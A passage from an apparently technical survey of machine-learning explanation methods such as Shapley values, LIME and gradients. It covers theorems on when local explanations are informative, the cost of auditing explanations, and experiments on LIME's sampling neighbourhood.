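- **Second feature unknown.** If only x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ is 0 half the time and ±1 otherwise, so the average output is ½ · 1 + ½ · (−3) = −1. If neither is known, it is 0. The difference is −1.
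- **Second feature known.** The output at (1, 0) is 1. If only x₂ = 0 is known, the average output is 0. The difference is +1.

The two differences cancel, so the Shapley value is 0. They also cancel at (−1, 0), and at the other two points both differences are 0. The cancellation comes from the outputs of −3 and +3 at the corners, such as (1, 1), where there are no data.

The remedy is to pool over what Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the extended support, which contains every combination of values the features take separately. In this example, it includes the corners, where the Shapley value is −2 or +2. Their main theorem is that a feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's output there doesn't depend on the feature.

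The proof writes the Shapley value of feature i as the difference between two weighted averages of outputs, one with feature i known and one with it unknown. The second average can't depend on feature i, so if the Shapley value is zero everywhere, the first can't depend on it either. The hard part is showing that this implies f doesn't depend on feature i.

In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the Shapley values. In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled rows are corners, so the pooled score rises from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a small pooled score on shuffled data limits the effect of removing the feature. They prove the same for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation of Shapley values, without assuming that the approximation is accurate.

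The repaired test errs toward keeping features. For a model that averages the two thermometers, it keeps both because their readings disagree in the shuffled data, even though either one would be enough on real data.

#### LIME

LIME can fail in the same way because its default sampler for tables also draws each column separately, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove no results about LIME. Suppose LIME treats both columns in the four-point example as categorical, and the 4 in the formula is changed to 2.56. With the default kernel width, LIME's exact coefficient for x₁ is then zero at all four data points.

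Shuffling also works for LIME in principle if the columns are categorical. Because the kernel gives extra weight to the input's own categories, a column's exact coefficients can be zero at every combination of categories only if the model ignores that column. But the extra weight is small, so the coefficients can be small too. Suppose a table has ten columns, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model returns the product of the first two. Flipping the first column always changes the output by 2, but LIME's coefficient for it is only about 0.09 in size. The guarantee fails for numeric columns because LIME's exact coefficients depend only on the model's average output in each combination of bins.

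#### Gradients

Plain gradients keep x₁ in the four-point example, because its slope is 1 at two points and −3 at the others, so the mean absolute gradient is 2. They fail when a feature affects the output only between the observed values. Suppose a feature's values cluster near −1 and near 1, and the model's output climbs from 0 to 1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. The gradient is zero at every data point, although the feature determines the output. Shuffling doesn't help, because it creates no values in the gap. If the clusters are equally large, Shapley values have an absolute value of 0.5 here, and so do expected gradients, which average along lines that cross the gap.

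A feature can also have a large pooled gradient without being needed. The thermometer model with weights 5 and −4 has large gradients for both readings, but on the data, either reading alone determines its output.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features K that makes the classifier's label predictable. The local score of K at x is the probability that another input with the same values for K gets the same label, and the global score is the average of this over x. They argue that a dataset with many features covers a negligible part of the input space, so a set K fitted to it may miss how features interact. Like Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they replace the observed rows with a distribution in which the features vary independently and every combination is possible. This suits the study of the model's logic, but it is less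 suited to predicting how the model treats real applicants, because it gives weight to combinations of features that no applicant has.

### Sampling error

Pooling over a random subset of the rows saves time but adds sampling error, as random baselines do, and the relative error is largest for small groups. In the two-group example, a random sample of 100 people from the 90/10 population contains about 10 members of group B, give or take 3. The estimated importance of x₂ is therefore 0.1 ± 0.03, an error of 30%. Reducing the error to 10% takes a sample of about 900 people.

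Baniecki and colleagues choose their more representative subsets with an algorithm called kernel thinning, which keeps about √n of n rows, so 10,000 rows shrink to about 100. To justify this they give a bound on the change in a pooled explanation:

‖G(full data) − G(subset)‖ ≤ C · MMD(full data, subset)

C is the maximum size of a local explanation. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the difference between two distributions. The version used here is the square root of the integrated squared difference between two smoothed densities.

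The bound, as printed, can't hold in all units. Measuring age in months instead of years leaves pooled Shapley values unchanged but divides this discrepancy by √12, about 3.5, and smaller units would bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality if the features are scaled so that both densities lie in a region of volume 1. The evidence that the method works comes from experiments on more than 50 datasets and doesn't depend on the bound.

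A better subset only brings the result closer to the one from the full dataset. If 90% of the full dataset is group A, a perfect subset gives 0.9 and 0.1.

### Regional explanations

An analyst can explain groups of inputs that the model treats alike, as an intermediate level between one explanation per input and one for the whole dataset. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) does this by fitting the LIME surrogates for all inputs together, with a penalty on differences between the surrogates of inputs that the analyst considers similar. Without the penalty, each input keeps its ordinary LIME explanation. As the penalty grows, the explanations merge into clusters and finally into a single one for the dataset, forming a tree from local to global.

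*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) begins with a model much like the two-group example, which uses one pair of features when a switch variable is negative and another pair when it is positive. The paper shows that Shapley values give credit to the pair that is switched off, even if all the features are independent and the calculation is exact. In the two-group model, with independent features that average zero, the Shapley value of x₂ for a member of group A is x₂ times half of group B's share of the population. This is 0.05x₂ in the 90/10 population and 0.25x₂ in the balanced one, although the model never uses x₂ for this person. The paper finds a similar problem with LIME, whereas the plain gradient for x₂ is exactly zero.

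Their method, R-LOCO, works as follows:

1. Train one predictor with all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every row, record how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is missing. This gives the row an importance profile.
3. Cluster the rows by their profiles, not by their feature values.
4. Assign a new input to the region of the nearest cluster, and report the average profile there as its explanation.

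If the clustering works, it separates the two-group model into one region where only x₁ matters and another where only x₂ does, whether group B makes up 10% or 50% of the data. The proportions then affect how precise each regional average is, but not what it measures. The clustering may still merge a small group into a larger one if the analyst chooses too few clusters.

As printed, the rule for the fourth step compares an input's total distance to the members of each cluster. This favours small clusters, because a cluster of 90 has nine times as many distances to add up as a cluster of 10. Amoukou and Brunel presumably mean average distances.

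Unlike LIME and gradient maps, R-LOCO also needs true labels and retrained predictors. Its profiles describe how useful each feature is for predicting the labels. A bank that wants to know how its existing credit model treats two groups of customers would get a more direct answer by averaging that model's gradients within each group.

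## What theorems say a local explanation can reveal

Someone who asks why a bank's model refused them a loan usually gets an explanation of only that decision. Several theorems published since 2022 concern what that person can infer from it about the model's behaviour at other inputs. The results are mostly discouraging, but they depend on what the person already knows about the model and what they want to find out.

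### Informative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, compare what the recipient knows before and after receiving an explanation. The recipient starts with a class F of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees of depth three. The prediction f(x) rules out every function with a different output at x. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation:

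F_predict = all g in F with g(x) = f(x)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation at x as f

Ruling out a few odd functions isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict. This quantity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, draw n inputs from the data distribution, toss a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and pick the function in the class that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average match over many such draws:

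Rₙ(F) = E[max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)]

The complexity is 0 if the class contains only one function, because the coin tosses cancel on average. It is 1 if the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the class can fit any labels.

Because the n inputs come from the data distribution, only outputs at realistic inputs count. If a linear model reads two thermometers that always agree and its gradient is (5, −4), the recipient can use only the sum of the entries, which is 1. Günther and colleagues give a similar example for Shapley values. Their data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, the model is constant within each cell of a grid, and the recipient already knows its average output. Adjusting the outputs away from the line can then produce the observed Shapley values without changing the output at any realistic input, so the values are uninformative.

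### Gradients and curvature

Suppose the recipient knows only that f is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at x is then never informative, provided the data have a positive density. Their proof starts with any function in F_predict that fits the n random labels well. None of the n inputs coincides with x, so one can bend the function in a small gap around x until its slope at x equals the gradient of f, without changing its outputs at the n inputs. The bent function belongs to F_explain and fits the labels equally well, so the complexity stays the same. Gradients at a thousand inputs would be no more informative, because one can bend the function near each of them.

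Knowing that the function f is almost linear doesn't help either. If f may contain tiny, high-frequency waves like those that can distort loss gradients, its gradient at one point reveals nothing about its overall trend.

The gradient becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on its size and a limit on how fast it changes. A limit on size alone is not enough. The second limit, which is a limit on curvature, means that the gradients at two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs.

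A model with one feature shows how much β matters. Suppose the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope is at most 1 in size, and the explained input is 0, where the output and the slope are both 0. With n = 1, the complexity is the largest output still possible at an input, averaged over random inputs. Before the recipient sees the gradient, the output at x can be as large as |x|, which averages 0.5. Afterwards, it can grow only as βx²/2 until the slope reaches 1.

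| Curvature limit β | Complexity before the gradient | Complexity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear functions) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 100, the gradient still counts as informative, although it reduces the complexity by only 1%. Günther and colleagues leave open which values of β are low enough for useful explanations. They point out that image classifiers with low curvature can be accurate.

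ReLU networks have no finite β because their gradients jump. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger learning rate can make gradients vary less, but this doesn't guarantee the bound that the theorem requires.

### Explanations for a whole region

The provider can attach a certificate to the explanation instead of limiting the class of models. The certificate states that within a distance r of x, the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance. Günther and colleagues show that a certified gradient is informative for all differentiable functions whose gradients have a known maximum size.

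Suppose a model's score at x is 0.6, its slope is 0.2, and the certificate gives r = 1 and δ = 0.1. At a distance of 0.5 in the direction of the gradient, the linear prediction is 0.7 and the error is at most δ · 0.5²/2 = 0.0125, so the true score lies between 0.6875 and 0.7125. Without the certificate, the slope of 0.2 might apply only very close to x. The certificate itself provides some of the information, because it rules out functions that bend sharply near x, whatever their gradient. The recipient also has to trust the provider that the certificate is true.

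An anchor consists of a rule, such as "income above 50 and no missed payments", and the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. If the share is 100%, the anchor is informative for any class of functions, because it gives the decision for every case the rule covers. But Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with a share of 99% is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

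### What "uninformative" leaves out

The 99% anchor shows how strict the definition is. Someone who learns that the bank rejects 99% of applicants in a region can predict the decision for a random applicant there with 99% accuracy. The anchor still counts as uninformative because Rademacher complexity lets one choose the function after drawing the applicants. A deep enough tree can give any n applicants any decisions and still reject 99% of the region.

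Shapley values are also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. But they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], so a recipient who knows f(x) can work out the model's average output. Günther and colleagues conclude that for complex models, explanations like these "do not provide any tangible information whatsoever about the decision function". This claim is stronger than what they prove about Shapley values and anchors. It is much closer to the truth for gradients, because changing a function in a tiny region around x can change its gradient at x while hardly affecting its average.

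Günther and colleagues treat LIME and SmoothGrad as related to the gradient and expect many of their results to hold for smoothing over small neighbourhoods. A wide neighbourhood probably wouldn't make these methods informative, as Günther and colleagues define it, because both methods compute averages, and a rich class of functions can fit n random labels with spikes too narrow to affect an average. A LIME coefficient would still give the recipient the difference between two average outputs, although the averages are over artificial rows.

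Under this definition, an explanation also doesn't count as informative if it makes some functions less likely without ruling them out. Training doesn't produce all differentiable functions equally often, so a recipient who knows how a model was trained might learn something from its gradient. The theorem could account for this knowledge only through a smaller class F.

Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation should only account for one decision, not help anyone reconstruct f. They reply that all these methods also probe f at other inputs, so the explanations should narrow down how f can behave there. They also doubt that a formal framework can judge explanations in isolation from each other. Their reply is a good argument for testing whether explanations constrain f in this way, but a recipient may be content with less, such as the exact slope at x, which the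 gradient gives whatever the model does elsewhere.

### Inferring the direction of an effect

A loan applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a statistical test between two possible behaviours of the model near x, such as a rising and a falling score. The applicant must choose between them using only the attribution. The test has one success rate for models whose score rises and another for models whose score falls, each measured on the least favourable model of that kind. Guessing without using the attribution always gives two rates that add up to 1, such as 0.5 each for a coin toss.

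Their main theorem is that with certain attribution methods, the two success rates never add up to more than 1. It has three conditions:

- **Method.** The scores must add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each score must depend only on that feature's own function and baseline values. SHAP, integrated gradients and expected gradients meet both requirements. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.
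- **Data.** The feature must be continuous, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of values that the question is about.
- **Model class.** The class must include functions that behave in either of the two ways near x and continue elsewhere in two linear pieces of any kind. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this, but linear models can't.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the applicant's income is 40 and the reference applicants have incomes of 20 or 60. The scores follow straight lines between the values in the table.

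| Income | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score from model B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Income has an attribution of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 under both models, but a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B. The gradients do differ, at +0.01 for model A and −0.01 for model B. Han and colleagues showed that every linear explanation of a nonlinear model fails in some neighbourhood, and here the attribution fails in the one the applicant asked about.

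LIME's default explainer for tables has the same weakness, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Two models can have the same average outputs inside and outside the applicant's income bin, and so the same income coefficient, even if one model's output rises as income increases around the applicant's value and the other's falls.

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the plain gradient is enough to answer one very local question perfectly, namely whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by more than δε, or by at most half of that. In their proposition as printed, a single δ works for any class of models that have a gradient at x. This can't hold for a rich class, because two models with the same slope at x can diverge arbitrarily close to x. The proposition does hold if the curvature is at most β and δ is at most ε/(2β), so it relies on the same condition that made gradients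 informative. The contrast with SHAP remains under this condition, because rounding off model A's corner at 50 and model B's corner at 30 leaves their gradients and attributions at 40 unchanged.

### From the worst case to trained models

One awkward pair of models is enough to prove the theorem, and such a pair may never occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models if the average of Xⁿ in the reference data is between 0.5 and 1.

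The printed result omits the condition that the reference data must average zero. With n = 2 and reference values split evenly between −0.87 and 0.87, the attribution has the wrong sign for 31% of the models. If all the reference values are 0.87, the average of X² is the same, but the error rate falls to about 1% because the baseline is close to the input and the attribution is roughly the slope times a short distance.

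Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, though these were small by later standards. They used five tables, including credit approvals and measurements of wine, and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature within 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on others. These tests ran LIME with samples from a narrow Gaussian around the input, so the results don't apply to LIME's default explainer for tables.

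All the methods did about as well as guessing on images. That result matters less for saliency maps as people use them, because people look at regions and each test concerned a single pixel. Changing one pixel slightly may hardly affect the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the main theorem unsurprising because a linear explanation obviously can't capture a highly nonlinear model. It considers its own theorems more troubling because they show attributions failing for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. This undersells the earlier result, because Models A and B have only two linear pieces each and the question about them has a one-word answer. *Sum-of-Parts* also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

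Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. To find out whether a higher income helps an applicant, one can enter several higher incomes and compare the scores. If there is a known limit on how steep the model can be, a few queries will usually show whether it responds to one feature. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in the output over 90% of the time. But an applicant who receives a letter from the bank usually can't query the model at all.

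### Auditing explanations without access to the model

The bank may also have reasons to make its explanations look good. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against relying on explanations when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. Applicants might guard against this by pooling their letters and checking the explanations against each other's decisions.

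*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* examines how many cases an auditor needs to check a model's local explanations. The auditor receives n randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, but can't query the model f. The explanation for a case x consists of a region around x and a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate f there. Its local loss is the share of the population in that region for which the classifier and f disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ and estimates how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

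To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall within its region. If each region contains one in 1,000 applicants, an auditor with 1,000 letters can expect only about one other applicant in each region. If the explanations are wrong for 10% of these neighbours, the auditor cannot tell whether every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region or a tenth of the explanations are wrong throughout their regions. With γ = 20%, the share of bad explanations is zero in the first case and 10% in the second. Measuring a local loss of 10% to within about 3 percentage points takes around 100 neighbours, and therefore about 100,000 letters.

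The paper proves that this cost is unavoidable in the worst case. If λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. For any method of auditing, there is a classifier and a set of explanations for which fewer cases give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. The paper also describes an auditing method for which the following number of cases is enough, apart from logarithmic factors:

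1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the relative error allowed in γ, and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share of bad explanations.

#### Many features

Regions tend to become tiny when there are many features. If the data are spread evenly, halving the radius of a ball divides the number of cases in it by 2ᵈ, where d is the number of features. This factor is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. If the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, d is the number of dimensions of that surface instead.

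In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That is at most one case in 19,683 for ten features and one in 1.2 billion for 20, so no pile of letters would be large enough for 20 features.

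This example is deliberately difficult, and the lower bound uses a different kind of explanation, which assigns a single class to a box. Neither result shows that every model with 20 features is impossible to audit. The bounds also depend on the smallest region, which may be unusually small. If only 1% of explanations have tiny regions, the auditor can leave them out, which adds at most one percentage point to the error in the estimated share.

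#### Saliency maps and LIME

The theorems don't cover SHAP, because a Shapley value has no obvious region. The paper includes gradients and LIME by arguing that they imply a region, but the software for these methods doesn't report one. A provider whose gradient fails the check could therefore always claim that the gradient was meant for a smaller region.

With LIME's default explainer for tables, a check could use plenty of real cases, because the neighbourhood covers almost the whole table. But LIME fits its surrogate to artificial rows, so the surrogate may do badly on real applicants even if the bank has been honest.

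A simpler check, which needs no regions, is to see whether people with identical explanations received identical decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* mentions earlier work on this approach. Default LIME can also fail this check, because its explanations depend only on the applicant's bins.

#### More access

The paper concludes that auditing explanations of models with many features requires more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. Passing the audit would be only a minimum requirement, because a surrogate can match the model closely and still mislead in other ways.

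An auditor who could query the model would avoid most of this work. They could generate 100 inputs inside a region, however small, and compare the explanation with the model's outputs. But the local loss is measured on real applicants, so the generated inputs would have to resemble them. Drawing each column separately, as LIME does, would not ensure that.

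## Experiments that vary LIME's neighbourhood

LIME can give two different explanations of the same prediction because it drew different random samples or because someone changed the neighbourhood it draws them from. Drawing more samples removes the first kind of difference but not the second. Many published experiments measure a mixture of the two.

### Random error

In an early experiment, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of six inputs. The model was a random forest trained on synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and within each region a different set of three features was supposed to determine the label. (The printed labelling rule compares a sum of non-negative numbers with zero, which would give every point the same label, so the real threshold was presumably higher.)

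The three features that LIME selected varied between runs, but they were consistently biased towards those that separate the regions. In several regions, LIME missed the features that matter locally. For one input, Zhang and colleagues reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth, and LIME then found the three local features. Drawing more samples from the original neighbourhood would not have corrected the selection.

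The same study includes a random forest that imitates COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. Zhang and colleagues consider these explanations trustworthy because they agree across runs and defendants. But this agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since LIME also repeatedly selected the features that separate the regions in the synthetic data.

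*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures of how well repeated runs agree. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index uses confidence intervals to check whether runs give the same feature the same coefficient. Later studies mostly use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features selected by both runs by the number selected by at least one. If two runs select five features each and agree on four, the Variables Stability Index is 80% and the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 67%.

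If the neighbourhood is wide enough, every run of LIME returns the same explanation, but that explanation approximates the model poorly. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore looks for the most stable explanation that still fits the model adequately. It measures the fit by R², which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs exactly.

Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* tested how the number of samples affects the stability of LIME's explanations, using data on Boston house prices and bicycle rentals. Gruber explained ten rows ten times each and averaged the standard deviations of the weights, which fell steadily as the number of samples increased. In separate comparisons on the house prices, explanations were less stable for an extreme outlier than for an average row, and less stable for a decision tree than for a linear regression.

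Adding features had no clear effect in Gruber's tests, but the housing data have only 12 features. Visani and colleagues found that LIME gave similar, low weights to almost all 100 features of a boosted-tree model. They attribute this to the kernel, which treats nearly all samples as equally distant when there are so many features. Drawing more samples would only make the estimates of these uninformative weights more precise.

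### Weights close to zero

A narrow kernel can make random error very hard to remove. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows two LIME explanations of the same photograph, produced by runs that differed only in the random seed. The explanations have a Jaccard index below 0.4, even though each run used 16,384 samples.

They trace the problem to the weight of a sample with k missing patches, which is exp(−k/σ²). With 20 patches and a kernel width σ of 0.25, the weight is e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, for a sample missing one patch and about 10⁻⁷⁰ for a typical sample, which is missing ten. Only about one sample in 50,000 is missing one patch or none, so most runs of 16,384 samples contain no such sample apart from the original picture. The regression's penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

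GLIME fixes this by including the weights in the sampling. It keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally. This converges to the same explanation as LIME, but much faster. At σ = 0.5, GLIME removes each patch with a probability of 1.8%, so about 30% of samples lack at least one patch, usually only one. A typical LIME sample at the same σ lacks ten patches and has a weight of e⁻⁴⁰.

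At σ = 0.25, however, GLIME removes a patch only about once in nine million draws, so a run of 16,384 samples would most likely contain only copies of the original picture. Every seed would then give the same explanation, which would contain no information about individual patches. A better sampler can't solve this problem, because the neighbourhood itself is too narrow.

The diagnosis also depends on the distance measure. Tan and colleagues count missing patches, but LIME's image software uses cosine distance by default. At the same width, cosine distance gives a sample missing half its patches a weight of about 0.25 or 0.5, depending on whether the exponent includes a factor of 2. The vanishing weights therefore come from Tan and colleagues' formula rather than the package's default settings.

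Tan and colleagues also criticise how LIME samples images, and this criticism doesn't depend on the weights. Each sample is a mixture of the picture and a fill colour. On ImageNet photographs, the distance from the original to a sample is about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, as expected when half of the values are set to zero. Changing the fill colour changes the mixtures and so the explanation, however many samples LIME draws. Tan and colleagues avoid this by adding noise around the input instead. With Gaussian noise, this amounts to SmoothGrad, so the stability bound for smoothed gradients applies, but the analyst still has to choose the size of the noise.

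### Kernel width

Changing only the kernel width can reverse the sign of the slope LIME estimates. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper trained a random forest on simulated data in which one feature has a wave-shaped effect. Around one input, the forest's predictions have a slope of about −4.5 in that feature, and LIME found this slope with a kernel width of 0.08. With a width of 2, LIME's estimate averaged +0.64 over repeated runs, so random error can't account for the change of sign.

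In a second simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and 0 beyond it. LIME recovered the correct local slope with kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Narrower kernels gave coefficients that varied greatly over 100 runs, and wider ones gave coefficients that approached the average slope over the whole range. For a linear model, any width worked unless it was too small.

Kopper recommends the smallest kernel width that still gives stable coefficients. This is sensible, but the chosen width depends on the computing budget, because more samples make the coefficients stable at narrower widths. Two analysts who follow the rule with different budgets could get different neighbourhoods and explanations.

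Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the surrogate's error at several widths. They compared LIME with LEMON, which also fits a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from a ball around the input. Their own method, HF-LIME, samples from the same ball but fits a surrogate made of several linear pieces. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicted probabilities for a random forest trained on measurements of wine.

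| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default here) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

At a width of 4, LIME's error is larger than that of a surrogate that always predicts 0.5, whose error can never exceed 0.5. A line fitted by least squares to enough of the test points would have a smaller error. LIME probably does so badly because it fits its line to samples spread like the data, while Shrestha and colleagues tested all three methods on points from the ball. At this width, the ball extends far beyond the data if the features have unit variance. LEMON trains on points from the same ball. At a width of 0.1, where the two neighbourhoods should be more alike, LIME's error is probably larger because few of its samples have much weight.

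Across all the tests, LEMON reduced the error by 47% compared with LIME, and HF-LIME reduced it by 65%. HF-LIME also changes the surrogate, so only LEMON's figure isolates the effect of the sampler.

### Choosing samples more carefully

Random sampling spends many queries on points that add little information. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose the samples in batches with a method called EAGLE. It starts with ten random samples and estimates the uncertainty of the surrogate's coefficients. Then it generates 1,000 candidates near the input and queries the model at the ten with the highest

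π(z) · zᵀVz

where π(z) is the distance weight and V is the covariance matrix of the coefficients, given the samples so far. The second factor is large if z tests a combination of features that earlier samples hardly covered. EAGLE then updates V and repeats the selection. V depends on the positions of the samples but not on the model's outputs, so EAGLE covers the neighbourhood efficiently without looking for places where this particular model behaves unusually.

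Chugh and colleagues repeatedly explained 50 inputs from each of six datasets, with 500 samples per run, and computed the Jaccard index of the five highest-ranked features.

| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
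| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GLIME was less stable than LIME on five of the six datasets, although it was designed to be more stable. Its guarantee of faster convergence applies only when both methods sample the same neighbourhood. An illustration in the EAGLE paper shows GLIME's samples packed tightly around the input, so GLIME probably had a narrower neighbourhood in this experiment, and narrower neighbourhoods need more samples.

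The results for DLIME, another baseline, cast some doubt on the whole comparison. DLIME selects rows of the training data by clustering, without random sampling, so repeated runs should agree perfectly. But Chugh and colleagues report Jaccard indices of only 0.12 to 0.41 for it. Either their runs varied something besides the random seed or their version of DLIME differs from the original.

The runs of 500 samples also used only a tenth of LIME's default number for tables. With ten times as many samples, random error falls to about a third. On COMPAS, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation and LIME 0.11 seconds, so LIME could draw many more samples in the same time. EAGLE makes most sense when each query to the model is slow or expensive. Its guarantee is that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of features. This assumes that the model's outputs are linear apart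 from noise, so it doesn't cover errors due to a poor choice of neighbourhood.

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, change the neighbourhood itself. Their method concentrates on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes:

1. Draw points close to the input.
2. Move each point by a small amount that changes its predicted class, then move the result back just far enough to restore the original class. This gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary.
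3. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to all the pairs.

The experiments on ABLE covered 18 models (three kinds of neural network on each of six tabular datasets), with 100 inputs per dataset and ten random seeds. The best of ABLE's four versions had an average R² of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME. For one network that classifies forest cover, the figures were 0.97 for ABLE, 0.03 for LIME and 0.02 for GLIME.

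However, each R² measures fit only within that method's own neighbourhood. Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE within a small radius of the input, where most smooth models are nearly linear, while LIME's default neighbourhood covers almost the whole dataset. The gap in R² therefore doesn't show that ABLE would fit better than LIME in the same region.

The comparison between LIME and GLIME is more informative. Their R² values differed by less than 0.06 for all 18 models. Khadka and colleagues describe 5,000 samples as typical, and if both methods used that many, random error was probably no longer limiting the fit. The poor fit came from approximating a nonlinear model with a line over a wide area.

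To measure stability, Khadka and colleagues compared the top five features before and after adding slight noise to the input. The average Jaccard index was 0.88 for LIME, 0.90 for GLIME and between 0.90 and 0.93 for the versions of ABLE. These differences are small, and the test doesn't isolate random error, because a faithful explanation may change when the input changes. One of the datasets has only six features, so any two lists of five share at least four, and the index can't fall below 0.67 for that dataset.

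ABLE and LIME also explain different things. For an applicant whom the bank would clearly reject, ABLE describes which features matter at the nearest point where the decision would change, while LIME with a narrow neighbourhood describes how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's current feature values.

### Inputs the model never met

All of these methods may query the model at points that would hardly ever occur in the data. The model's outputs there can depend on chance details of training, and the surrogate fits these outputs along with the others.

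With LIME's default explainer for tabular data, most of the sampled points can be ones that never occur in the data. For the two thermometers that always agree, LIME puts the readings in different quartiles in 75% of its samples. If the readings in the input agree, these samples still account for 74% of the total weight at the default kernel width, so the explanation mostly describes how the model behaves when the thermometers disagree.

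Gruber warns that such points could distort an explanation, but reports seeing no harm from them. He suggests that common models make moderate predictions where data are sparse. This is plausible for the random forests in most of his tests, because a regression forest averages outcomes from the training data and so can't predict extreme values. Neural networks don't have this limit. Researchers have also used such points to produce explanations that don't match how a model behaves on real data.

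Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", which would rarely appear in a classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps with other words. For each pattern of deletions, the language model must write one fluent sentence that keeps the remaining words unchanged. Each explanation uses 20 of these sentences, half meant to preserve the predicted class and half meant to change it.

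The experiments tested explanations of 150 correct predictions by classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The texts were 50 film reviews, 50 abusive posts and 50 ungrammatical sentences. Human annotators had marked the words that justify each label. The measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scores give 0.5.

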